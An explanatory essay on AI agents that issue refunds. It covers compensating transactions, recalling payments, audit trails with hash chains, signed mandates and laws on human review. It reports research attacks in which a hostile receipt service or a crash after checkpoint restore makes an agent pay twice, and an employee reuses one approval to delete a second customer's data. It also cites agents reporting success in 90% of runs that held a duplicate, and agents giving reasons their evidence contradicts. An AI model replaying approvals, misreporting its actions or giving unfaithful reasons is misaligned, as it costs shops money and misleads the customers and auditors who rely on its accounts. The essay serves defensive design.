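
In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how software can use compensation. A saga is a long job that a programmer splits into short transactions, each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose the shop's software marks the lamp as returned, refunds $40 and then orders a replacement. If the order fails, the software charges the customer $40 and removes the return from the stock record. But each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so the customer may already have spent the refund.

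Compensating for a transaction does not put everything back as it was. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods. The sale may have led the store to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. Somebody has to decide in advance whether cancelling the sale also cancels the stock order, and whether the customer gets cash or store credit.

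The method also assumes that the compensation will succeed. Korth and colleagues require the software to finish a compensating transaction once it starts. This is reasonable inside a database, but the shop's charge may fail if a customer has spent the $40 and has only $15 left. The shop is then owed $40, which is about what an hour and a half of an employee's time would cost.

### How far a payment can be recalled

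The chance of recovering the money depends heavily on how the shop sent it.

| Payment | Before it settles | After it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Card refund | The shop can sometimes cancel it, often only on the same day | The shop needs a new charge, which the customer can dispute |
| Ordinary US bank transfer | The shop's bank may be able to stop it | The shop can reverse certain errors within five banking days, and otherwise can only ask |
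| US instant payment | There is almost no time to act | The shop's bank can ask for the money, and the other side can refuse |
| Cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin | The sender can sometimes replace it before the network confirms it | Only the recipient can send it back |

Card rules protect the cardholder much better than the shop. A customer often has around 120 days to dispute a charge, while a shop that refunds the wrong person has no similar right to take the money back. Some cryptocurrency issuers can freeze tokens they have issued, but this does not repay the sender.

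Nacha sets the rules for the ACH network, which carries ordinary US bank transfers. A sender may reverse a payment that was a duplicate, went to the wrong recipient or was for the wrong amount. A few other errors also qualify. Stockman Bank gives the example of a payment sent on the wrong date.

The listed errors include many of an agent's clerical mistakes but not its mistakes of judgment. If the agent pays a refund twice, the shop can reverse the second payment. But if it refunds a customer who falsely claims that a lamp was cracked, none of the listed errors applies, because the agent sent the intended amount to the intended person. For such cases, the recoverable share in the threshold formula should be close to zero.

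Even a permitted reversal may fail, because the recipient's bank does not have to process it and can return it if the account has too little money, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). Stockman Bank says a reversal must be for the full amount, so a shop that paid $400 instead of $40 would have to take back $400 and then send $40, leaving the customer without the $40 in the meantime. The shop has to notify the customer but does not need their permission.

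For any other mistake, the shop's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money. The recipient's bank may refuse, but it must answer within ten banking days. Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024) set April 1, 2025 as the start date for that requirement. A shop that checks a sample of its refunds once a month will find most errors too late for a reversal and would then depend on such a request.

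### Harm that remains after the correction

Korth and colleagues describe a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them taken. One customer books the last five, so the airline turns away another customer who asks for three. When the first customer cancels, the database correctly shows 95 seats taken, but the second customer still has no seats. Korth and colleagues call this result acceptable for a database, though it would be less acceptable to the customer who was turned away.

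Paying a wrongly refused claim later may not undo the harm. If a shop refuses a valid $600 claim and pays it six weeks later, its accounts will be correct. But if the customer borrowed at high interest in the meantime, the $600 doesn't cover the interest, and the shop will probably never learn about it.

Closing an account can have effects that reopening it may not undo. By the time the shop reopens the account, it may have deleted the receipts, cancelled a subscription and sent a supplier's payment back. A reversible closure would suspend the account first and keep the data for a few months.

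A message is even harder to take back. A newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish notes that Gmail gives users up to 30 seconds to stop an email, after which the recipient has it. TinyFish argues that a $4,000 hotel booking with free cancellation is easier to reverse than a $4 automated reply confirming availability to the wrong vendor. If the shop's agent tells a customer's employer that the customer committed fraud, a correction sent later cannot make the employer forget the accusation.

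### Restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also create a new error. Wang and colleagues, citing two earlier papers, warn that a restored agent may repeat payments that have already gone through.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes an agent pay twice. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference number and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which sends back a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The system restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it sends $500 again with a new reference number, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

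Zheng and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated bank. It paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. The test was small and used a single model, Qwen3-32B, but any agent that loses its record of a payment may send it again.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that produced two payments from one human approval. The agent ran on LangGraph, which saves a checkpoint after each step. After the user approved an invoice, the next step both paid it and fetched a receipt. An attacker made the receipt fetch fail, so the step never finished and LangGraph never recorded the payment. When the agent was restored from the checkpoint, the invoice was still listed as approved and unpaid, so the agent paid it again.

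Having the agent record the payment before making it does not fix this, because if the agent fails between the two actions, its records will show a payment that was never made. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 30 payment tasks, causing a failure between the two actions each time. Paying first went wrong in 28 tasks, and recording first in 29.

Those figures measure how badly things go after a failure at the worst moment, not how often such failures happen. Wu and colleagues found that the restored agent had lost track of an action outside the system in only 40 of 1,735 runs (2.3%) under more ordinary conditions. But few of those runs involved outside services, so the rate could be much higher for an agent that makes payments all day.

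### Why a duplicate check can miss a reworded request

Payment systems have long used idempotency keys to guard against accidental repeats. The key is a label that the sender attaches to identify the request. If the same key arrives twice, the system returns the first result and does not pay again.

This works well with ordinary software, which repeats a request exactly, but an agent writes the request anew each time. It may invent a new reference number, as in the $500 transfer, or describe the lamp as "damaged" where it first wrote "cracked". Zheng and colleagues note that even with a model's randomness set to zero, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change its wording.

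Whether the check detects a repeated request depends on how the software makes the key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software computes the key from selected fields of the request and, by default, looks for a match over the past 24 hours. If those fields include the agent's description of the damage, a new description produces a new key, and the check misses the repeat. It also misses an identical request if the operator restores the agent after a weekend, because the original is more than 24 hours old. But if the key uses only the customer and the amount, a customer who returns two cracked lamps of the same price within 24 hours gets only one refund.

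Li (2026) ran nine models through simulated billing, email and other services in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, the most extensive test of current models. When a service carried out a request but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked the records before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25%.

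Checking the records fails in the second case because a payment that never left and one still in transit both produce an error message and an empty record. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows the longest time a request could take. When delays could run to two hours, waiting up to an hour before retrying still led to duplicates in 16% of runs.

Letting agents attach keys to every request cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that an agent retried with the original key produced a duplicate. In two other cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries produced duplicates. The agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so a shop cannot rely on its agent to report a double refund.

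An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the service receiving the request checks it. In Sah and colleagues' main test, which used two small open models, agents duplicated the action in 53% of trials when they simply retried it. Attaching keys lowered that only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognized them. Those three tasks produced no duplicates when keys were attached.

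For refunds, the shop's software should create the key from the claim number, and the agent should not be able to change it. The payment system should keep the key for as long as anyone could reopen the claim. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second language model compare each new request with earlier ones, which might help when there is no claim number. They had not built this, and the model would sometimes misjudge whether two requests mean the same thing.

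### Whether an agent may reverse a decision by itself

Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 business survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's actions. It is less clear whether the agent itself should be allowed to reverse them.

The best argument for letting an agent undo wrong decisions without waiting for an employee is speed. An agent that compares the shop's ledger with the bank statement every night can find a double refund while the shop still has the right to reverse it. It can also pay a customer whose $600 claim it wrongly refused that morning, before the customer's rent is due. If a fault affects hundreds of customers, more are affected each day the correction waits for an employee.

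However, much of this argument supports stopping the agent rather than taking money back. An agent that discovers it has been paying refunds twice can stop paying them at once without charging anyone. The shop then loses no more money, and a person can decide what to do about the refunds already sent.

Taking back a refund is riskier because the customer has relied on the first decision. Suppose the agent mistakenly reverses a correct $40 refund by charging an account that holds $25, and the bank adds a $35 overdraft fee. If the shop then returns the $40, the customer is still $35 worse off.

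Other decisions may depend on the first one. *DART* (2026), which proposes recovery software for agents, warns that undoing one step can invalidate later completed work. If the shop sent a replacement lamp because the refund record showed a return, removing that record makes the replacement look like an error too.

Reversing a decision repeatedly can lead a shop to pay twice. Suppose the agent refunds $40 on Monday, charges the $40 again on Wednesday and refunds it again on Friday. Because each payment takes days to appear, the customer may see only the charge and dispute it with the bank. If the bank sides with the customer and Friday's refund also arrives, the shop has paid the customer $80 instead of $40. An employee who opens the file would also have trouble telling which decision stands.

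### Four rules and one bad recheck

A shop could limit reversals by setting a time limit, allowing only one reversal per case, notifying the customer first, or requiring a person to approve any reversal that takes something from the customer. The earlier example of an agent that rechecks 9,700 refunds is a useful test of these limits. The agent proposes about 210 charges, and roughly 190 of them would take back money that customers deserved to keep.

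| Rule | Mistaken charges that still go through |
|---|---|
| No rule | 190 |
| The agent may reverse only refunds from the past seven days | About 44 |
| The agent may reverse each case once | 190 |
| Customers get notice, and half of those wrongly charged object in time | 95 |
| A person must approve, and catches 60% of the mistakes | 76 |

A time limit does surprisingly well here, but only because it blocks most charges, correct or not. It would allow about five of the roughly 20 correct charges. The shop would give up around $600 to spare about 146 customers a wrongful charge, which seems a good trade. The limit should apply only to taking money back. A customer whose valid claim the shop refused in March should still be able to get paid in June.

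Allowing one reversal per case prevents the back-and-forth over the lamp but not the first wrongful charge. Worse, it would stop the agent from returning the money to the 190 customers. Korth and colleagues have a similar rule for databases, where a compensating transaction cannot be undone. That is safer in a database because the software has an exact record of what the first transaction did, while an agent may be wrong about whether the lamp was returned. The rule works if a second reversal goes to a person instead of being blocked.

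**Notice** to the customer brings in the person most likely to know the facts. It should arrive before the charge and give the amount, the reason and a simple way to object. The figure of one half is a guess, and many people don't read messages from shops. Silence may only mean that the customer never saw the message, as in the Michigan fraud cases, so a person should review the case if the customer doesn't answer.

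**Human approval** probably works better than it appears to in the table, because a reviewer who notices a pattern can stop the whole batch. A normal month also has so few reversals that reviewing them all takes little work.

An approval has to cover one specific charge and expire after one use. Zheng and colleagues showed how an employee could reuse one. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, the agent deletes it, and the employee restores the agent to the moment just after the approval. The agent still holds the approval and can use it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts worked when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but the server rejected them when it also kept a list of used approvals.

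These rules work best together. A shop could let its agent stop future payments, cancel an unsettled duplicate and pay a claim it had wrongly refused, within the usual caps. For a charge against a customer, the shop could require notice, a person's approval and a time limit, with a longer limit for proven fraud. The agent should also need new evidence before it pays a refused claim, because otherwise some customers will learn that they can get paid by asking again.

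## What an audit trail has to record

Without a record of the first decision, an employee can't check whether a reversal is based on new evidence or whether someone has already used an approval. An audit trail is a record that shows an outsider what a company decided, on what evidence and by whose authority. Most software keeps logs, but programmers write them to find bugs and include whatever seems useful at the time. Tallam argues that an audit record should have the same fields for every decision, so that someone can reconstruct a case long afterwards.

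### The questions an outsider would ask

The questions people will use an audit trail to answer determine most of its fields. An auditor wants to know whether the shop follows its own rules, and a customer whose claim failed wants to know why. A court may ask what the shop knew at the time and who had allowed the agent to act.

| Question | What the shop has to record |
|---|---|
| What did the customer ask for? | The request, its date and a claim number |
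| What did the agent have in front of it? | Every record it retrieved, and when |
| Which rule applied? | The policy version and clause |
| Would the same system decide the same way again? | The model, its instructions and its settings |
| Who allowed this? | The chain of authority, with limits and an end date |
| What happened? | The action, the amount and the payment reference |
| Did a person check? | Who, what they opened, how long they took and what they decided |
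| Did the decision stand? | A link between any reversal and the original |

The evidence field should include everything the agent retrieved, even records it never mentioned, because agents often retrieve evidence that contradicts their conclusions and ignore it. The policy field should include the policy's version, because a shop that shortened its return period in November should still judge October's decisions by October's rules. Recording the model's version also helps the shop find every customer affected by a bad update.

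Tallam wants the audit trail to record the whole chain of authority, from the manager who first delegated the power through any agents in between. Each link should show the limits that applied when the manager or agent passed the power on, because a manager's own limits may have changed later.

### A complete entry for a $300 refund

A customer reports that a $300 glass table arrived cracked. The amount is above the shop's $250 threshold, so a clerk has to approve the refund. An invented but complete entry might look like this:

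| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | No. 48,213, November 12, 2026, 14:02:44 UTC | Logging software |
| Request | Claim C-7731, received at 09:14: full refund for a table that arrived cracked | Help desk |
| Evidence retrieved | Order 55102, the customer's photograph and courier report D-881 ("parcel dropped"), all at 09:15, with a fingerprint of each file | Software that fetches records |
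| Policy | Returns policy, version 12, clause 4: full refund for transit damage reported within seven days | Policy database |
| Agent | Refund agent 3.4, model release 2026-10-01, instructions version 27, randomness set to zero | Agent platform |
| Proposal and stated reason | Refund in full, because the courier's report confirms the damage | The agent |
| Authority | The head of customer service lets the agent refund up to $500 a claim until December 31, with a clerk's approval above $250 | Permission system |
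| Human approval | Clerk 17 opened the case at 13:58:02, viewed the photograph and the courier report, and approved one payment of $300 at 14:02:41 (4 minutes 39 seconds) | Approval system |
| Action | 30,000 US cents to the original card, payment key C-7731-1, accepted at 14:02:43 | Payment processor |
| Earlier entry reversed | None | Logging software |
| Hash of entry 48,212 | 7be2… | Logging software |
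| Hash of this entry | c41d… | Logging software |

Only one row comes from the agent. If the agent filled in the others too, an auditor would be checking its story against itself.

The time spent on a review is useful to record but easy to misread. A clerk who approved $300 after three seconds almost certainly didn't look at the photograph, but a recorded time of 40 minutes may include time away from the desk.

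Nobody should edit the entry afterwards, even to add a reversal. If the courier later reports that the photograph shows a different table, the charge gets a new entry, which lists the new evidence and identifies 48,213 as the decision it reverses. The shop's software can keep a separate index so that anyone who opens the first entry also finds the second. The entry for a refusal needs to include the amount refused and the exact message sent to the customer, since there is no payment to record.

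### Making changes visible

The last two rows of the entry make tampering easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the one before:

hash of entry *n* = *H*(hash of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*)

Suppose a dishonest employee changes the $300 in entry 48,213 to $30. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the employee replaces that hash too, entry 48,214 still contains the old one. An auditor's program recomputes the hashes from the first entry onward and reports the first mismatch. The software in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also numbers the entries, so it can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

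However, somebody who controls the whole log can change one entry and recompute every later hash in moments. The shop can detect this only if it keeps a recent hash where that person can't change it. One option is write-once storage, which prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date. If the shop saves a hash there every midnight, an employee can still rewrite the current day's entries undetected before midnight, but the shop can detect changes to entries from earlier days. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) saves its hashes on a blockchain, and *Mandato* (2026) proposes sealed timestamps from an outside provider. For a small shop, emailing the latest hash to its accountant every night would probably give similar protection.

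All this proves only that an entry has not changed since the shop saved the hash, not that the entry is true. If the agent reports that it compared the photograph with the order but never opened the photograph, the chain will preserve the false statement.

An unbroken chain of entries also does not prove that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness too, but this can hold only for actions that pass through its software, because a refund made outside it creates no entry and so leaves no gap in the chain.

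### Checking the log against someone else's

A shop can find missing entries by comparing its log with a record that the agent doesn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends doing this in both directions. Every refund in the payment processor's records should have an entry in the shop's log, and every paid refund in the log should appear in the processor's records. The processor has no record of refusals, so the shop has to check those by matching the help desk's list of claims against the decisions in its log.

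In an example invented by Zhao, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The mail system records the delivery, but the separate system that issues permissions has no record of an approval. The click shows that somebody using that account confirmed something, but it doesn't count as an approval under the firm's policy. If the permission records are complete, this one email disproves the firm's statement.

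Similarly, if a shop says that "a person approves every refund over $250", Zhao would first have it name the policy version, the period, the records that would confirm or disprove the statement, and who writes them. The shop might then state that, according to the approval system and the processor, a clerk approved every refund over $250 in October before payment. One unapproved $300 refund that month would disprove this. If the shop has lost a day of approval records, nobody can confirm the statement, even if every other refund was approved before payment.

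### Why the agent's reason is weak evidence

A customer who asks why the shop refused a claim will usually be given the agent's stated reason, which is the least reliable part of the audit entry. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no special access to how it reached that answer. The explanation may be right, but it is closer to a plausible guess than a record of how the agent made the decision.

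In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open models chose between candidates with short written profiles, then named something supposedly missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In about 32% of the specific reasons, the profile did contain that fact. A refund agent making the same mistake would refuse a claim "because there is no courier report" when the report is in the file.

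Rastogi also added the missing fact and asked again. In one set of tests, this changed the models' choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so the stated reasons seemed to matter somewhat. The result did not hold for three other models. In another set, even an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile the model had criticized than to one it hadn't mentioned, which suggests that some of the effect had little to do with the reason given.

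Current commercial models are much larger and may do better, but they also have this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which frontier models contradicted themselves, for example by answering "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer.

A better way to find out why an agent made a decision is to change one fact and run the case again. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. A model judges this generous. If adding the word "secretly" reverses the judgment, an honest explanation should mention the secrecy. A shop could likewise rerun a refused claim after changing the age of the customer's account from three days to three years. If the agent now pays, but originally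 cited only the photograph, the reason it gave the customer was incomplete.

Such a test needs the original evidence, instructions and model settings, which is another reason to record them. The shop should first rerun the case unchanged, because if the agent's decision changes anyway, a different decision in the test doesn't show that the account's age mattered. The shop also has to run the test before the provider retires the model version that made the original decision.

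The log should still record the agent's stated reason. A clerk can check a reason such as "There is no courier report" in seconds, and the result may settle the case.

### Signed mandates

The authority field can hold a mandate, which is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may do. A mandate is stronger than a line in the shop's database because the signature lets other companies check that nobody has altered the statement. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for agents that shop on a customer's behalf.

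When Google announced its payment protocol AP2 in 2025, an intent mandate recorded what the user had asked for and a cart mandate recorded the particular purchase, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, instead has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, approving one exact purchase. The open mandates do roughly the job of the old intent mandate. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026, PYMNTS reported.

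In a worked example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user signs open mandates that let an agent buy a pair of gold sneakers from one named shop for up to $200 within the next hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key. Before the sale goes through, ordinary software at the shop and the payment companies checks that the purchase is within the user's limits. AP2 does not leave this check to a language model, because it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

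If the user is present, they can sign the closed mandates themselves. A shop can also escalate a purchase to the user for approval if it is unsure whether the purchase fits the limits.

Mandates could help with refunds too. The shop signs the checkout, which in the sneaker example includes "30-day returns", so neither side could plausibly claim in a dispute that the shop had promised 14 days or 60. The shop could also have a manager sign a mandate for its own refund agent. *Mandato* applies the idea to agents' actions generally and ties each log entry to the mandate and version in force.

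But a valid mandate doesn't show that the agent chose well. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with $5,000 to plan a family vacation. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each payment is within the budget, and each company delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman writes that authorizing an agent to spend doesn't authorize it to judge. According to its documentation, AP2 aims only to limit the damage when an agent chooses badly.

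Wagman would include more of the user's wishes in the mandate, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Software can check a rule like that. A rule for judging whether a photograph shows a cracked table is much harder to write, so a refund agent with a signed limit of $500 can still pay $300 to someone whose table was fine.

AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep mandates or how they retrieve them in a dispute. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft that may help. The draft proposes Intent Services, which would let companies involved in a payment look up what the consumer had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

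### What Article 12 asks of logs

The EU AI Act's *Article 12*, which applies from December 2027, requires much less than the entry for the $300 refund contains. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly lists these as minimum requirements for all high-risk systems. The guide also notes that Article 26 requires companies using high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six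 months.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't mention policy versions, amounts, chains of authority or protection against tampering. Zhao points out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A company could therefore keep the logs Article 12 requires and still be unable to show who approved a payment.

### Privacy and storage

A detailed audit trail collects customers' names, photographs and complaints in one place, where a thief or a curious employee might find them. The simplest protection is to leave the files in their original systems and put only their hashes in the log. Each hash should cover random text as well as the data, because otherwise someone could identify a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matches.

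The shop may also have to delete a customer's data without breaking the chain. To allow this, *aiAuthZ* stores personal content encrypted in separate fields and calculates each entry's hash from a fingerprint of that content. The shop can then erase the content and still verify the chain. But once the photograph is gone, an auditor can confirm only that the agent paid $300, not whether it should have. The shop should therefore keep the evidence at least until the customer's deadline to dispute the decision has passed.

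Recording how long clerks spend on each case also means monitoring employees closely. If managers use the times to set quotas, clerks will work faster and review less carefully, and some will leave a case open while they do something else. It would be better to use the times to find rushed approvals than to rank clerks by speed.

The cost of storage is a weaker objection. If each entry takes five kilobytes, the shop's 10,000 monthly decisions take 50 megabytes. One three-megabyte photograph per decision would add 30 gigabytes a month. Storing a year's worth of photographs would cost about $7 a month, at a monthly rate of two cents a gigabyte.

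### Reading the log

An unread log can help after a disaster, but it won't prevent one. Knight Capital's staff received warning emails and didn't act on them.

Reconciling the log with the payment processor's refunds every day is probably the most useful routine. Suppose the processor paid 320 refunds totaling $14,900, and the log has 319 totaling $14,600. One $300 refund has no entry, and a clerk can look for it while the agent's other records are still recent. The software should match individual refunds as well as totals, since a missing $40 entry and an invented $40 entry would cancel out. It should also list claims that have had no decision for several days, since these can amount to refusals.

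A supervisor could check each week for entries with missing fields, approvals that took only a few seconds, and sudden changes in how often the agent relies on a particular policy clause. If refusals for a missing warehouse scan triple in a week, the scanner may be broken.

The shop should also track what share of decisions it later reverses, with separate figures for grants and refusals. It has to count each reversal against the month of the original decision. Suppose the agent refused 500 claims in October, and clerks had overturned 40 of them (8%) by the end of December. In December the agent refused 1,000 claims, and clerks overturned 50 refusals, mostly from November. Dividing 50 by 1,000 gives 5%, so the agent seems to have improved, but most of the customers refused in December have not had time to appeal.

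A low reversal rate can also mean that customers have given up or that clerks rarely overrule the agent. The shop can check by having someone reexamine a random sample of unchallenged decisions. If 8% of unchallenged refusals are wrong, the same rate as for appealed ones, the shop owes money to many people who never complained.

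## What the law requires and who bears the loss

A customer can use an audit trail to challenge a decision only if the law gives them a way to challenge it. No major law requires a person to review a $40 refund. Existing legal duties mostly concern refusals of credit, medical treatment or public benefits, and several require a human reviewer only if the customer asks for one.

Legislators wrote most of the rules on who pays for a mistake before software could spend money by itself, so courts will have to decide how far those rules apply to agents.

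### Which decisions a person must review

| Law | Decisions it covers | When a person must be involved | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | In force |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Much the same decisions | Afterwards, on request | In force |
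| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Listed uses, including credit scoring and public benefits | While the system is in use, but not for each decision | Starts December 2, 2027 for these uses |
| California: SB 1120 | Health insurers' denials, delays or changes of care on grounds of medical necessity | Before the decision | In force |
| California: privacy rules on automated decisions | Significant decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education or health care | On request, through an opt-out or a human appeal | Companies must comply from January 1, 2027 |
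| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decisions with a major effect on a person's rights | On request | In force |

China's law, which is not specific to agents, lets people demand an explanation of a decision that has a major effect on them and refuse to have software alone make it.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. However, a company can automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. At many businesses, Article 22 therefore gives people a right to appeal automated decisions.

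The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have denied making a decision, and the lender could have pointed to an employee who had followed the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

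The same reasoning could apply to refunds. If a shop buys fraud scores from another company and its clerks refuse almost every claim with a score above 80, Article 22 may still cover those refusals even though the clerks sign them. The scoring company may also be responsible for them.

Article 22 of the GDPR also requires that the refusal have a legal or similarly significant effect on the customer. Refusing a refund on a $40 lamp probably doesn't, but a decision about a small sum may still be covered. In 2021 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to the ride-hailing company Ola, whose software deducted money from drivers' earnings when it judged their rides invalid. An agent that takes back a refund also takes money from someone based on its own judgment, though a court might find a single $40 charge too trivial.

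For human review to be meaningful, European privacy regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 Amsterdam's appeal court found that Uber had used automated decisions to dismiss several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. A clerk who has 18 seconds for each refusal would have trouble meeting this standard.

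Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, said the rewrite would move the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states left the change out. That suggests the prohibition will survive, but the draft is not final law.

### Britain moves review to afterwards

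The UK copied Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it. Under the 2025 Act, a company may let software make most kinds of significant decision by itself. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if a person gives only token approval.

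Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) concludes that payment firms whose agents act without meaningful review need systems that let customers challenge the result. A British lender can now let its agent refuse 1,000 applicants and have staff review only the cases of those who object. If 50 object, the other 950 get no human review, even if they were wrongly refused. This saves a lot of labor, but the protection now depends on applicants knowing they can ask for a review and thinking it worth the effort.

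### Article 14 and its later start

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The overseer must be able to interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system (activeMind.legal). Another article requires companies that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

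None of this requires a person to approve decisions in advance. A bank could let its agent refuse loans while an employee watched and had the power to intervene. The Act requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to agree before anyone acts on a match.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness is a weak standard, because most people who missed an error in the programming experiment were confident that they hadn't, and training about automation bias might not have changed that. Requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors would be more useful, though that standard would be harder to set for every industry.

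The list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. The list would probably have covered Robodebt and MiDAS if they had been AI systems in the EU. It leaves out ordinary refunds, and the credit category exempts systems for detecting financial fraud.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union postponed them in July because the technical standards were late and several countries had not set up their regulators. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley, a law firm, gives August 2, 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act already allowed that later date for such systems if they were on the market before its rules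 applied.

Older systems can also be exempt. According to Cooley, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays materially the same. A lender could buy a credit agent in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. But agents change more often than most products, so whether they stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

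### Only a clinician may refuse

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes close to a rule that an agent may grant a request but only a person may refuse one. Health insurers may use AI in deciding whether to cover treatment, and may let it approve requests, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make those decisions, taking into account the patient's medical history.

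Texas has since barred automated systems from making such denials, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each one personally and use independent judgment. These laws suit health care better than retail, because wrongly refusing treatment can do harm that a later payment doesn't repair.

A clinician can sign a denial without exercising clinical judgment. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine claims. An insurer that gave doctors 1.2 seconds per denial could still argue that a doctor had made each decision. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment is harder to satisfy that way, provided that someone checks the records.

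California's privacy regulator counts a person as really involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Decisions that meet all three conditions fall outside the state's rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, the company must let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

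US federal law instead requires lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for refusing credit, or tell them how to get those reasons, whatever software the lender used. It doesn't require a person to review the refusal. Because an agent's stated reasons can be unreliable, a lender may find it harder to give the true reasons than to give reasons that appear to comply.

### What financial regulators expect

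Financial regulators have mostly told firms to apply existing duties to agents. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that explicitly cover AI agents. Banks would assess each use of AI by its impact, complexity and how much they rely on it, then set controls to match, including human oversight. The approach is similar to Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, but it comes from a regulator that supervises the banks directly.

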